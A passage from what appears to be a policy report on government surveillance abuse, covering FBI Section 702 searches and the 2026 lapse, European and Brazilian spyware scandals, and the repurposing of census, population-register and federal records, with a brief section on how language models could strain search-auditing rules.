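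These searches were abuses, but most were probably not misuse in this report's sense. Most seem to have been careless, and nobody has shown that the FBI used the results to ruin a donor or weaken a candidate, as it tried to ruin King. But since the system allowed a careless search for 19,000 donors, it would also have allowed a malicious one.

The FBI's reported searches for Americans then fell sharply. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

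| Year | Reported number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | Searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

ODNI's statistics confirm the last three figures. The 119,383 figure comes from FBI statistics quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and it fits the "nearly 120,000" in the Associated Press's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). The two larger figures come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*.

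The newer figures understate the number of searches for Americans because an address that agents search for a hundred times counts as one term. They can also overstate it, because if agents run a batch of 50 terms and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

### Did the rules cause the fall?

The largest drop in FBI searches of Section 702 data came from a change to the software. FBI systems used to include this data in a search unless the agent excluded it, so many agents searched it without meaning to. When the FBI reversed the default so that agents had to ask for the data, the number of searches fell by about 94 percent in a year, without agents needing to become more honest or careful.

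The later drop, from 57,094 to 5,518, is better evidence that rules can work. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote some internal FBI procedures into law. An agent must now write down the reason for a search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer beforehand. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days, and the FBI must punish repeated mistakes. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts compliance at 98.9 percent, while The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the privacy board's figure was 98.5 percent. If those rates applied to all 7,413 terms, about 80 to 110 of them would have broken the rules, far fewer than the earlier 278,000.

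The FBI had introduced most of these procedures before 2024, so it is hard to know how much the statute added. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general also found fewer improper searches, but could not conclude that the problem was "entirely in the past" because the review covered only one year. FBI employees told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made colleagues reluctant to search the data at all.

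A more serious problem is that the counts for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers discovered that FBI agents were using a filter that listed the people who had been in contact with a given foreign target. An agent could pick an American from the list and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so agents probably did not record a reason or get approval, and nobody counted or audited the results. The department took several months to decide that these were searches, and the FBI switched the filter off in early 2025. Just Security therefore argues that the true totals are unknown.

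The Volokh Conspiracy presents the filter as less worrying, describing it as a dropdown menu that helped agents narrow their searches. This view has some merit, since an agent who is allowed to read all of a target's messages can find the Americans among them without a filter. But the filter makes finding them much quicker, and finding them is the step the 2024 rules were meant to control.

Despite the missing searches, the recorded fall could still be a fair guide to the trend if agents had always used the filter at about the same rate. But if they turned to it because ordinary searches now required paperwork, some of the fall came from agents switching to a tool whose searches nobody counted. No one kept records that would show which happened.

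Other agencies' figures don't show the same improvement. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023, 7,845 in 2024 and 7,724 in 2025. The FBI's total rose by about a third in 2025, but its searches in the sensitive category that includes politicians and journalists more than tripled. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that the FBI had refused to explain why. He takes the rise as clear evidence of abuse, but the rise alone doesn't prove that, because such searches can be legitimate.

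### The ruling that stayed secret

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection for another year but criticised how the agencies were searching the data. Its opinion is still secret. The public learned of the ruling from *The New York Times* on 9 April, and The American Prospect (2026) quotes its report that the judge had "objected to tools" that agencies built to help analysts process messages. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the press reports, the FBI had been using a second filter much like the one it had switched off, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

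If those reports are right, the court found the same kind of violation two years in a row and let the collection continue both times. The court can limit or end the government's authority, but a judge who believes that the programme protects the country will be reluctant to stop all of it over how analysts search the results.

The government has also resisted publishing the opinion. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for its release by 15 May, but the administration ignored them, according to Senator Wyden's office (2026). The 2024 law allows 180 days to review such opinions for release, and that period ended on 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported eleven days later that the opinion was still secret. *Senators* (2026), an article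 on the website VPNLab, describes an October letter in which Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November.

This weakens one of the better reforms of the previous decade, the rule that the government must publish important opinions. Because of that rule, Americans learned in 2023 about the searches for donors and protesters without needing a leak, but in 2026 they needed one again.

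### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has a *sunset*, a date on which it expires unless Congress renews it. Goitein points out that few surveillance laws have one. A sunset is supposed to solve the problem of future governments, because a system that has become dangerous ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Members of both parties wanted to require a warrant for searches about Americans, a proposal the House had rejected on a tied vote in 2024. Congress could not agree and passed short extensions. Senator Wyden backed a 45-day extension after Senators Cotton and Warner agreed to press for the release of the surveillance court's opinion, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). By early June, a three-year renewal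 with modest reforms but no warrant requirement looked possible.

Then President Trump named Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, had little background in intelligence and was known for using his housing post to accuse the president's opponents of mortgage fraud. The director has power over Section 702 because he and the attorney general jointly sign the certifications, and the attorney general consults him on the search rules. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice. Even John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters that "we don't need a weaponized DNI", according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

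On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against extending Section 702. The same day, Trump named a different nominee for the permanent post, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, but said that Pulte would still serve "for a short while". In the Senate, Wyden proposed a five-week extension with a few transparency measures, and Cotton blocked it, according to *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026), from Wyden's office. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

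The collection continued after the statute lapsed. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had explained the day before that the court's certification would stay in force until March 2027. Companies still have to hand over messages and risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they refuse. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. Goitein also expected little danger, since the court would probably deal quickly with any company that challenged an order.

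In one respect, the episode is encouraging. Presidents had usually chosen intelligence directors whom both parties could tolerate. When Trump broke that norm, members of Congress objected even though it did them some political harm, and Clayton had replaced Pulte by October. But their objections did not interrupt surveillance, and the agencies could use the same data under Pulte as before. A sunset that takes effect nine months late is useful for forcing a debate, but it gives people little protection from an official who has just taken office.

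The dispute is now about when to renew Section 702. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and many of them want a warrant requirement. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to renew the law before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Some senior Democrats also want to renew it this year. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702", according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Warner agrees with Himes about the timing, while Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms.

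Himes and Warner have a substantive reason to hurry. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and in November three senior officials warned Congress that delay could lead to deaths. But 27 groups signed a letter against using the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described it as open on 4 December.

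### Language models and the meaning of a search

Little is public about how the agencies use language models on Section 702 data. A law review note, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, examines a change in the programme's procedures that probably concerns AI. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models for this work weakens the rules that protect Americans. Neither shows that an agency has used a model against political opponents.

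The rules could fail, though. They apply when an official searches for an American, and they require a record of the search term. If an analyst asked a model to read everything a foreign diplomat received this year and list the people who seemed sympathetic, the answer might name fifty Americans even though the request named none. The analyst would learn more from it than from fifty separate searches, but under a narrow reading of the rules, may not have searched for an American. The filters raised a simpler version of this problem, and Justice Department lawyers took months to decide how to classify them.

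The law review note proposes that the first test of whether an automated step is valid should be *human observability*, meaning whether a person can see what the software found. This test would catch the list of fifty names. It would do less about the earlier step, in which a model might read a million private messages and show an official only one. The official's question would then matter more than any search term, so a useful audit would have to record officials' questions and the model's answers.

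Models could also help the auditors. Justice Department lawyers can review several thousand search terms a year, but probably not several million. A model could check each stated reason as the agent enters it and flag the weak ones. That depends on the officials who run the system, and in 2024 they had not even classified the existing filter as a search.

### Does the system correct itself?

The history supports a hopeful reading and a gloomy one.

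| Activity | Time before the public knew | Who exposed it | What happened to the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamrock, 1945–1975 | 30 years | Senate inquiry and the press | Ended |
| COINTELPRO, 1956–1971 | 15 years | Burglars, then a reporter | Ended |
| Minaret, 1967–1973 | 8 years | Senate inquiry | Ended; later surveillance needed a court order |
| Warrantless wiretapping, from 2001 | 4 years | Officials who talked to a newspaper | Congress legalised much of it |
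| Bulk telephone records, 2001–2015 | 5 years in part, 12 in full | Press, then a contractor | Ended |
| Improper FBI searches, 2020–2022 | Up to 3 years | Justice Department and surveillance court | Continued under tighter rules |
| First FBI filter, to early 2025 | At least a year | Justice Department and surveillance court | Switched off, but similar tools reportedly remained |

On the hopeful reading, the delays have become shorter and official bodies now do much of the work that burglars and leakers once did. The abuses also seem less vicious. There is no public evidence that the FBI has recently tried to drive a civil rights leader to suicide, and an agent who wants to look up a donor must now give a reason that an auditor will read.

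This comparison makes the recent record look somewhat better than it is, because the table can't include undiscovered abuses. A similar list drawn up in 1974 would have omitted Shamrock, which had been running for 29 years.

The reforms limited some surveillance. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records, and FISA stopped a good deal of casual wiretapping. But the government's overall capability has grown through every round of reform. It stopped collecting telegrams under Shamrock, but it now collects the messages of nearly 350,000 targets. Officials also had little personal reason to fear exposure. The convictions of Felt and Miller were the most serious punishment of senior officials in any of these rounds, and both men received pardons. Drake and Snowden, who talked to reporters, faced charges that could have put them in prison for decades.

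Both readings fit the facts reasonably well, because correction and growth happened together. Comparing the speed of correction with the speed of the damage is more useful for judging a future AI system. At the rate Shamrock reached in its later years, 150,000 telegrams a month, analysts reviewed 1.8 million messages for each year the programme went undiscovered. With cheap language models, a government could read the whole population's messages in that time, so a delay that was tolerable when analysts read by hand might no longer be tolerable.

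Elections are the clearest case. A presidential campaign lasts about a year from the first primaries to the vote, and every abuse in the table stayed hidden for about that long or longer. A president who used the system to win re-election could therefore expect to secure a second term before anyone found out, and to have four more years to choose who would investigate.

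## What happened when other democracies bought phone spyware?

In Poland, government agents hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. They broke into it 33 times between April and October of that year, according to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines hacked phones. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages. The governing Law and Justice party won, though nobody can show that the hacking changed the result. The public did not learn of the hacking until December 2021.

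The agents used Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus and its rival Predator secretly take over a phone, so the operator can read its messages, photos and files and switch on the microphone and camera. Graphite, made by Paragon, mainly copies conversations from apps such as WhatsApp. Encryption doesn't stop any of the three because they read messages on the phone itself.

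Although none of these tools depends on AI, democracies with quite different courts and oversight bodies have bought them, so we can compare what those institutions did.

The European Parliament made the first broad comparison. In July 2021 journalists and researchers published the Pegasus Project, based on a list of about 50,000 phone numbers of possible targets (European Parliament, *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law*, 2023). In March 2022 the Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA. The committee's report, by the Dutch member Sophie in 't Veld, condemned abuses in several countries (*Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration*, 2023). In June 2023 the full Parliament called on governments to stop using spyware by the end of that year unless they met basic conditions (Greens/EFA,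 *Parliament calls for end to surveillance spyware*, 2023). The Parliament had no power to enforce this, and most of the legal consequences have come since.

### Poland and Hungary

Poland's anti-corruption bureau received Pegasus in autumn 2017. A parliamentary commission later spent more than two years investigating, and naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?* summarises its 700-page report. Most of the 25 million złoty for the purchase came from a fund meant for purposes such as helping victims of crime. Nobody applied for the security accreditation that the system needed, and NSO, the maker of Pegasus, had access to parts of the system.

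The commission's chair, Magdalena Sroka, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that some services had at first refused to use Pegasus because they thought it unsafe, and that the police had concluded in 2017 that Polish law did not allow it. The national prosecutor argued that the law did allow it. Polish courts had to approve the surveillance, but Sroka said agents put "manipulated facts" into their applications, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026). The bureau had justified hacking Brejza by pointing to a corruption case at the city hall his father ran, but the commission found no grounds for using Pegasus on him, a judge, a prosecutor or the mayor of Sopot.

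In April 2024, after the change of government, the justice minister told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people. Prosecutors now treat 44 people as victims, but the investigation is still growing, so the other targets were not necessarily legitimate. Its nine suspects include former heads of the anti-corruption bureau, both counter-intelligence services and the police. Prosecutors have also indicted a former deputy justice minister. Law and Justice politicians call all this revenge, and the party's leader said nearly all its members would skip the secret part of the December debate.

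The Pegasus Project's list contained about 300 Hungarian phone numbers, including those of journalists, lawyers and an opposition mayor. Amnesty International's laboratory found traces of Pegasus on several of the phones, though a number's presence on the list doesn't prove that the phone was hacked. A senior member of the ruling party later admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus. Hungarian law lets the justice minister approve national security surveillance without a judge. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2016 that this gave people too little protection, but Hungary kept the system.

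Hungary's data protection authority investigated and found nothing illegal. Orbán's government had created the authority to replace the earlier commissioner, so its independence was in doubt. Its finding may still have been correct, because the law let a minister approve surveillance on vague grounds. Prosecutors closed their own case in June 2022. Hungary's new government can now open the files, as Poland's did.

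### Greece

Nobody in the Greek state admits to using the spyware Predator. Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, learned in March 2022 that it had infected his phone. The National Intelligence Service, known as EYP, had also tapped his calls. He had suspected the wiretap in 2020 and asked Greece's independent communications privacy authority about it. Before the authority could answer, the government changed the law to stop it from telling people about wiretaps ordered on national security grounds. Greece's highest administrative court later found that ban unconstitutional.

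Four months after Koukakis's discovery, the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis learned that someone had tried to infect his phone too. EYP had separately been tapping his phone. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis called the wiretap a mistake and said he had not known about it. The head of EYP and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

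In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to the marketing of Predator spyware. The court found that the spyware had been used against 87 people, including politicians, journalists, military personnel and business leaders, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report*. It sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months in prison, of which they would serve at most eight years. They remain free until their appeal, due in December.

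The court had convicted the sellers without identifying the buyer. *Honouring of membership obligations to the Council of Europe by Greece* (Castel and Kumpula-Natri) reports a prosecutor's observation that EYP had also been watching a third of Predator's victims. In 2021 EYP obtained 15,475 wiretap orders, including renewals. Even if each order covered a different person, that is only about 0.15 percent of the population, so you would expect EYP to be tapping none of 87 people chosen at random. It was watching about 29 of the 87 victims. Some overlap could be innocent, since public figures interest more than one spy agency, but a third is hard to explain that way. Intellexa, the company behind Predator, also says it sold only to governments. In July 2026 a lawyer for the victims cited an Israeli court filing in which Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, admitted selling the system to Greek authorities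 (Carassava, 2026, *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*).

Greek institutions have nevertheless declined several times to pursue the state's role. A Supreme Court prosecutor cleared EYP and the politicians in July 2024, after an investigation that questioned only two confirmed victims. In April 2026 the court's chief prosecutor, Konstantinos Tzavellas, refused to reopen the case. The European Commission records concern about a conflict of interest because he had supervised EYP during part of the period under investigation. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that parliament asked him to explain and he declined, saying that a prosecutor should not have to answer to politicians for a judicial decision.

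The opposition then tried to force a parliamentary inquiry. Under parliament's rules, 120 of its 300 members can demand one even if the majority objects, but a member of the governing party argued that this inquiry needed 151 votes because it involved EYP and therefore concerned national defence. The proposal lost by 155 votes to 6, according to Millet News' *Parliament rejects surveillance probe* (2026). The majority had engaged in constitutional hardball by using a disputed reading of the rules to block an inquiry that the rules seemed to guarantee. In July, the majority on another committee refused to summon Dilian, and a minister argued that parliament could not call people who held no public office, The Press Project reports. Koukakis has now taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

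### Spain, Italy and Brazil

Spain both used phone spyware and was targeted with it. In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that spyware operators had targeted or infected the phones of at least 65 people connected with Catalan politics, mostly between 2017 and 2020. The targets included members of the European Parliament and every Catalan president since 2010. The head of Spain's intelligence service, Paz Esteban, told a closed parliamentary committee that the service had monitored 18 of them with a Supreme Court judge's approval, but nobody has officially explained the targeting of the other 47.

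Two weeks after Citizen Lab's report, the Spanish government announced that someone had used Pegasus a year earlier to copy data from the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and his defence minister. Many people suspected Morocco, which denied involvement. A judge closed the case in 2023 because Israel would not cooperate, reopened it in 2024 after France sent new evidence, and closed it again in January 2026.

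The Italian case began on 31 January 2025, when WhatsApp warned about 90 people in some two dozen countries that Graphite had targeted them. Seven had Italian numbers, including Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and activists from a group that rescues migrants at sea. Parliament's intelligence committee, which an opposition member chairs by law, inspected the agencies' records and reported within about four months. It found that the agencies had lawfully monitored two of the activists in an investigation of irregular migration, but it found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Cancellato. A week later, Citizen Lab confirmed that Graphite had infected another Fanpage journalist's phone. The committee's report did not identify who was spying on the journalists.

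Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, used a simpler tool called FirstMile, which queries the mobile network to locate a phone. An official could type in a number and see roughly where its owner was. The agency bought it at the end of 2018 and used it without court orders under President Jair Bolsonaro until 2021. The newspaper *O Globo* revealed this surveillance in March 2023. The federal police counted more than 60,000 location checks and concluded that a group inside the agency had spied on judges, members of Congress and journalists. In June 2025 they accused more than 30 people, including Alexandre Ramagem, Bolsonaro's intelligence chief.

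| Country and tool | Known targets | Who approved it | Who exposed it | Time until exposure | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, Predator | 87 people | Nobody admits using it | Citizen Lab; European Parliament technicians | Up to 2 years | Four people linked to the sellers convicted, pending appeal; EYP cleared |
| Poland, Pegasus | 578 people, with 44 recognised victims so far | Courts | Apple; Citizen Lab | 4 years | Nine suspects; former deputy minister indicted |
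| Hungary, Pegasus | About 300 numbers of possible targets | Justice ministry | Journalists; Amnesty's laboratory | About 3 years | Prosecutors closed the case in 2022; new government in 2026 |
| Spain, Pegasus and a similar tool (Catalans) | At least 65 people | Supreme Court judge for 18; unknown for the rest | WhatsApp; Citizen Lab | About 3 years | Intelligence chief dismissed; court cases in Barcelona |
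| Spain, Pegasus (ministers) | Prime minister and several ministers | Unknown, possibly a foreign state | Spanish government technicians | 1 year | Judge closed the case twice |
| Italy, Graphite | At least 7 people | Prime minister's office and a prosecutor for the activists; unknown for the journalists | WhatsApp; Citizen Lab | Up to 2 years | Committee report; contracts ended; criminal investigations |
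| Brazil, FirstMile | More than 60,000 location checks | Agency staff, without a court | A newspaper | 4 years | Police accused more than 30 people |

### Did anyone's approval stop the hacking?

Only Poland and Spain sent requests for this kind of surveillance to a judge. In Greece, one prosecutor attached to EYP, the national intelligence service, approved its ordinary wiretaps. There were 15,475 orders a year, or about 60 every working day, which left the prosecutor about eight minutes for each.

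Judges in Poland had more time but no good way to check what the agents told them. The target of the surveillance doesn't know about the hearing and has no lawyer there, so nobody can correct false claims. Polish officials have also said that the courts did not know which tool the agents would use. A judge could have thought she was approving a wiretap on future calls, when Pegasus would also copy years of old messages.

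In Spain, the national ombudsman reviewed the 18 approvals and found them legal and well reasoned. That may well be right, because Catalonia's government had held an illegal independence referendum in 2017 and the state had some reason to investigate its organisers. But one of the approvals covered Pere Aragonès, who later became Catalonia's president and whose party's votes Sánchez needed to pass laws. Even when a court confirms that the intelligence service had a legal reason to monitor a politician, it cannot control how the government uses what it learns about a negotiating partner.

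In these countries, no judge is publicly known to have refused to let an agency hack a politician. But judges may have refused some requests without the public finding out, because a refusal leaves no infected phone for a laboratory to find.

Polish agents had to give written reasons when they requested approval, so investigators could compare those reasons with the facts years later. In Greece, nobody has produced such a request for Predator, which leaves investigators with much less to check.

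### Who noticed?

No domestic oversight body uncovered any of these operations. Most were discovered through a phone company's warning or by an outside laboratory. Ewa Wrzosek, the Polish prosecutor, found out from an Apple alert. Technicians at the European Parliament found the attempt on Androulakis's phone. Spanish technicians examined Sánchez's phone to protect the government, not to check on its agencies.

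Some oversight bodies lacked the powers they needed. Castel and Kumpula-Natri note that Greece's communications authority can inspect telephone companies but cannot investigate spyware on a phone. Italy's committee did useful work after WhatsApp raised the alarm, which suggests that even a competent overseer may need someone else to tell it where to look.

Outside laboratories could help because spyware leaves traces on a phone, which its owner can hand over for examination. FirstMile worked through the mobile network, so examining a target's phone would not have revealed it, and the public learned about it from a newspaper. An AI system that analyses messages or camera footage the government already holds would also leave no traces on the target's phone, so Apple couldn't warn anyone about it and Citizen Lab would have nothing to examine. Examining phones, the most successful method of discovery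 in these cases, would therefore be useless against much AI surveillance, unless the system kept records that somebody outside the agency could read.

### Does accountability need a change of government?

Poland and Brazil have gone furthest in pursuing senior officials, and both did so after the government changed. While Law and Justice was in power in Poland, the opposition-controlled Senate held hearings on Pegasus but could not compel witnesses to attend. A commission with that power began work only in 2024.

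Governments that stayed in office sometimes responded. Sánchez dismissed Esteban within a month of Citizen Lab's report, and a Barcelona judge investigated her. Sánchez had a practical reason to act, because his minority government depended on the votes of a Catalan party whose leaders were among the targets. Mitsotakis had his own majority and did not need Androulakis's votes. He accepted two resignations, survived a vote of no confidence and won the June 2023 election, 15 months after the scandal broke. Hungarian voters also re-elected Orbán less than a year after the Pegasus revelations.

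This fits the experimental evidence that few voters abandon their own party over democratic principles. It also suggests that victims get some accountability from a sitting government when it needs their support. People without votes in parliament, such as the Italian activists, have less leverage.

A change of government doesn't guarantee accountability either. Brazil's police also accused the head of ABIN under the new president of obstructing their investigation, which he denied. In Poland, Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a privacy group, told naTemat that the commission's report should lead to changes in the law. Prosecuting former officials may deter their successors, but it doesn't help judges check future surveillance applications.

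Greece also shows that a democracy score may capture little of this. The Economist Intelligence Unit's latest index, which Castel and Kumpula-Natri quote, places the country among 26 "full democracies". The rating is defensible because Greek elections are free and power changes hands, but neither has yet led to an answer about who was operating Predator.

### The cases nobody has heard about

These countries are included because somebody exposed their misuse of spyware, so they are not a random sample of buyers. A government that uses it lawfully has no misuse to expose. Dutch intelligence reportedly used Pegasus to help find Ridouan Taghi, a drug trafficker whose gang was behind several murders, and few people outside the Netherlands noticed.

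NSO told the PEGA committee that it had sold Pegasus to 14 European Union countries. Three of them (21 percent) have had major scandals over their own governments' use of it: Poland, Hungary and Spain. If outsiders discover only half of such cases, the true number would be six, or 43 percent. Nobody knows the discovery rate, and laboratories can usually examine only the phones of people who suspect something or receive a warning. The known cases show that buying spyware can lead to serious abuse in a democracy, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

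The same problem affects the evidence about who discovered the abuse. If an inspector quietly stops an improper operation in its first week, no newspaper reports it, so a list of public scandals will always make internal checks look worse than they are. The Polish police's objection in 2017 is a rare public example of such a check, and we know of it only because other agencies went ahead and a later parliament investigated them.

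Examining every use a country made of a tool, including those nobody had complained about, would give a better estimate. Poland has come closest to this, because its new government could count everyone its predecessor had targeted. But the 44 recognised victims are only those prosecutors have identified so far, and the files on the other targets are mostly secret.

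## What happens when data collected for one purpose is turned to another?

Polish officials had to buy Pegasus before they could hack an opposition campaign. A government that repurposes its own records already has the data and the computers, so it only has to change what the data may be used for. Repurposing is therefore the most direct test of the premise that the rules governing a system will last as long as the system does.

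It usually happens in four steps:

1. An agency collects data for a stated purpose, often with a promise about who will see it.
2. A war, an election or a new policy changes what the government wants.
3. Lawyers find a new reading of the old rule, or the legislature changes the rule.
4. Officials use the data for the new purpose.

People can weigh a promise about how their data will be used only when they hand the data over. If a government withdraws that promise ten years later, they can't take the data back.

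### The American census in wartime

The 1929 US census law let only sworn census staff see individual answers and barred anyone from ever using the information to the detriment of the person it described. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, who quote the law in *Discussion*, have traced how the government withdrew this unusually strict promise.

The Census Bureau kept this promise for a decade. When the FBI asked about people under investigation, including a Japanese American, the bureau refused. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a law to open the records. The bureau's director, William Austin, led the opposition, and the government dropped the idea early in 1940, partly because the law might discourage people from answering that year's census.

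Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working within days to change the law, but his bill stalled in the House. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, Capt proposed an executive order to bypass the law, but that failed too. The budget director then refused to put the repeal into the administration's war powers bill, so Capt arranged for an amendment to reach a House committee. The amendment became law in late March 1942, less than four months after the attack.

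The Army could begin removing people from the West Coast without knowing their names because the Census Bureau had already supplied tables counting residents of Japanese ancestry in small areas. Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, told LAist that these tables "revealed no one's individual identity" but did show which blocks to visit. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables *meso data*, meaning counts for areas small enough to help target a group. The government confined about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. The bureau could say it had named nobody, but it is hard to see how the tables complied with the clause about detriment.

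After the law changed, the bureau also gave out names. In August 1943 the Secret Service, investigating threats against President Roosevelt, asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau answered within seven days, which suggested to Seltzer that such requests were routine. The wartime provision expired in 1947. The bureau apologised for the tables in 2000, but its release of names was not confirmed until Anderson and Seltzer published the documents in 2007.

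The bureau continued to supply tables after the apology. In 2003 it gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it wanted the counts to choose languages for airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd".

The confinement of Japanese Americans did more harm than most misuse, although it was not misuse in the strict sense, because the government was not punishing dissent or weakening rivals. It also happened without democratic backsliding. An elected president and Congress changed the legal limit through ordinary legislation, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans. The limit had worked while a director was willing to defend it, but a frightened majority could override it.

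### The Dutch population registers

Dutch towns had kept population registers since the nineteenth century. By the late 1930s they used a standard card for each resident, which recorded religion along with address and family details. Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant who inspected the registers, also wanted every adult to carry an identity card. In March 1940 the government turned him down because it thought the idea treated ordinary citizens as suspects and went against Dutch tradition.

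Germany invaded two months later, and Lentz designed an identity card for the occupiers. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, and officials could check their answers against the existing cards. About 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died, or 73 percent, compared with around 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

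The registers don't explain all of that difference. The Netherlands also had a Nazi civilian administration, cooperative police and few places to hide or escape to. Where no suitable register existed, the authorities could make one, as the French police did in Paris in 1940. But good records saved the occupiers work and made it dangerous to ignore the order. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry. They destroyed only about 15 percent of the cards, and the Germans shot twelve of the people involved.

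Conquest differs from erosion because a country's own norms don't restrain an invader. The Dutch government of 1940 had shown admirable restraint about identity cards, but it still left every resident's religion on file. Americans can reasonably treat conquest as a remote risk, while Estonians or Taiwanese can't. When a democracy erodes from within, some courts, journalists and elections usually still function while the rules are changing, so people have a chance to object.

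### Federal databases since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to break down "information silos". They were to give officials he designated access to all unclassified agency records, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money.

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars an agency from sharing a person's records with another agency without that person's consent. But it allows sharing for a "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting the data, and each agency writes its own list of routine uses. An agency can therefore often allow itself to share more by publishing a notice.

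Tax records have stronger protection. After President Nixon tried to use them against his enemies, Congress made them confidential in 1976, with only the exceptions listed in the law. For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax, on the understanding that it would not help to deport them. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under an exception for criminal investigations.

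ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied roughly 47,000. The law requires an agency making such a request to name the officials personally working on the investigation, and ICE named one. Spending one minute on each person would have taken that official more than ten years of full-time work.

Judges accepted the agreement in principle but rejected how the agencies carried it out. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the mass sharing. The following February, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement because the statute lets the IRS share addresses for genuine criminal investigations. Two days later Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by not checking that ICE had supplied an address for each taxpayer, as the statute requires. A judge in Massachusetts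 also barred ICE from using the addresses, which it had by then held for about six months.

Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, holds data on about 79 million people. In July 2025 the government agreed to let ICE search it, and 20 states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of those states' data in August, mainly because the agencies had reversed an old policy without properly explaining why. After they wrote an explanation, he ruled in December that ICE could have basic details, such as the addresses of people in the country unlawfully, but not medical records. The August ruling had rested largely on procedure, so the government could undo much of it by supplying the missing explanation. States had more success with food aid, where another judge stopped the Agriculture Department from forcing 21 of them to hand over recipients' files.

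Social Security records, which the government keeps mainly to pay pensions, have come closest to being used for party politics. In spring 2025 a judge barred most access by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, but the Supreme Court lifted the order in June. In January 2026 the Justice Department said in a court filing that a DOGE employee had signed a "voter data agreement" with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The department said it had seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data. If the employee had used the data to help the group, that could well have been misuse in the strict sense.

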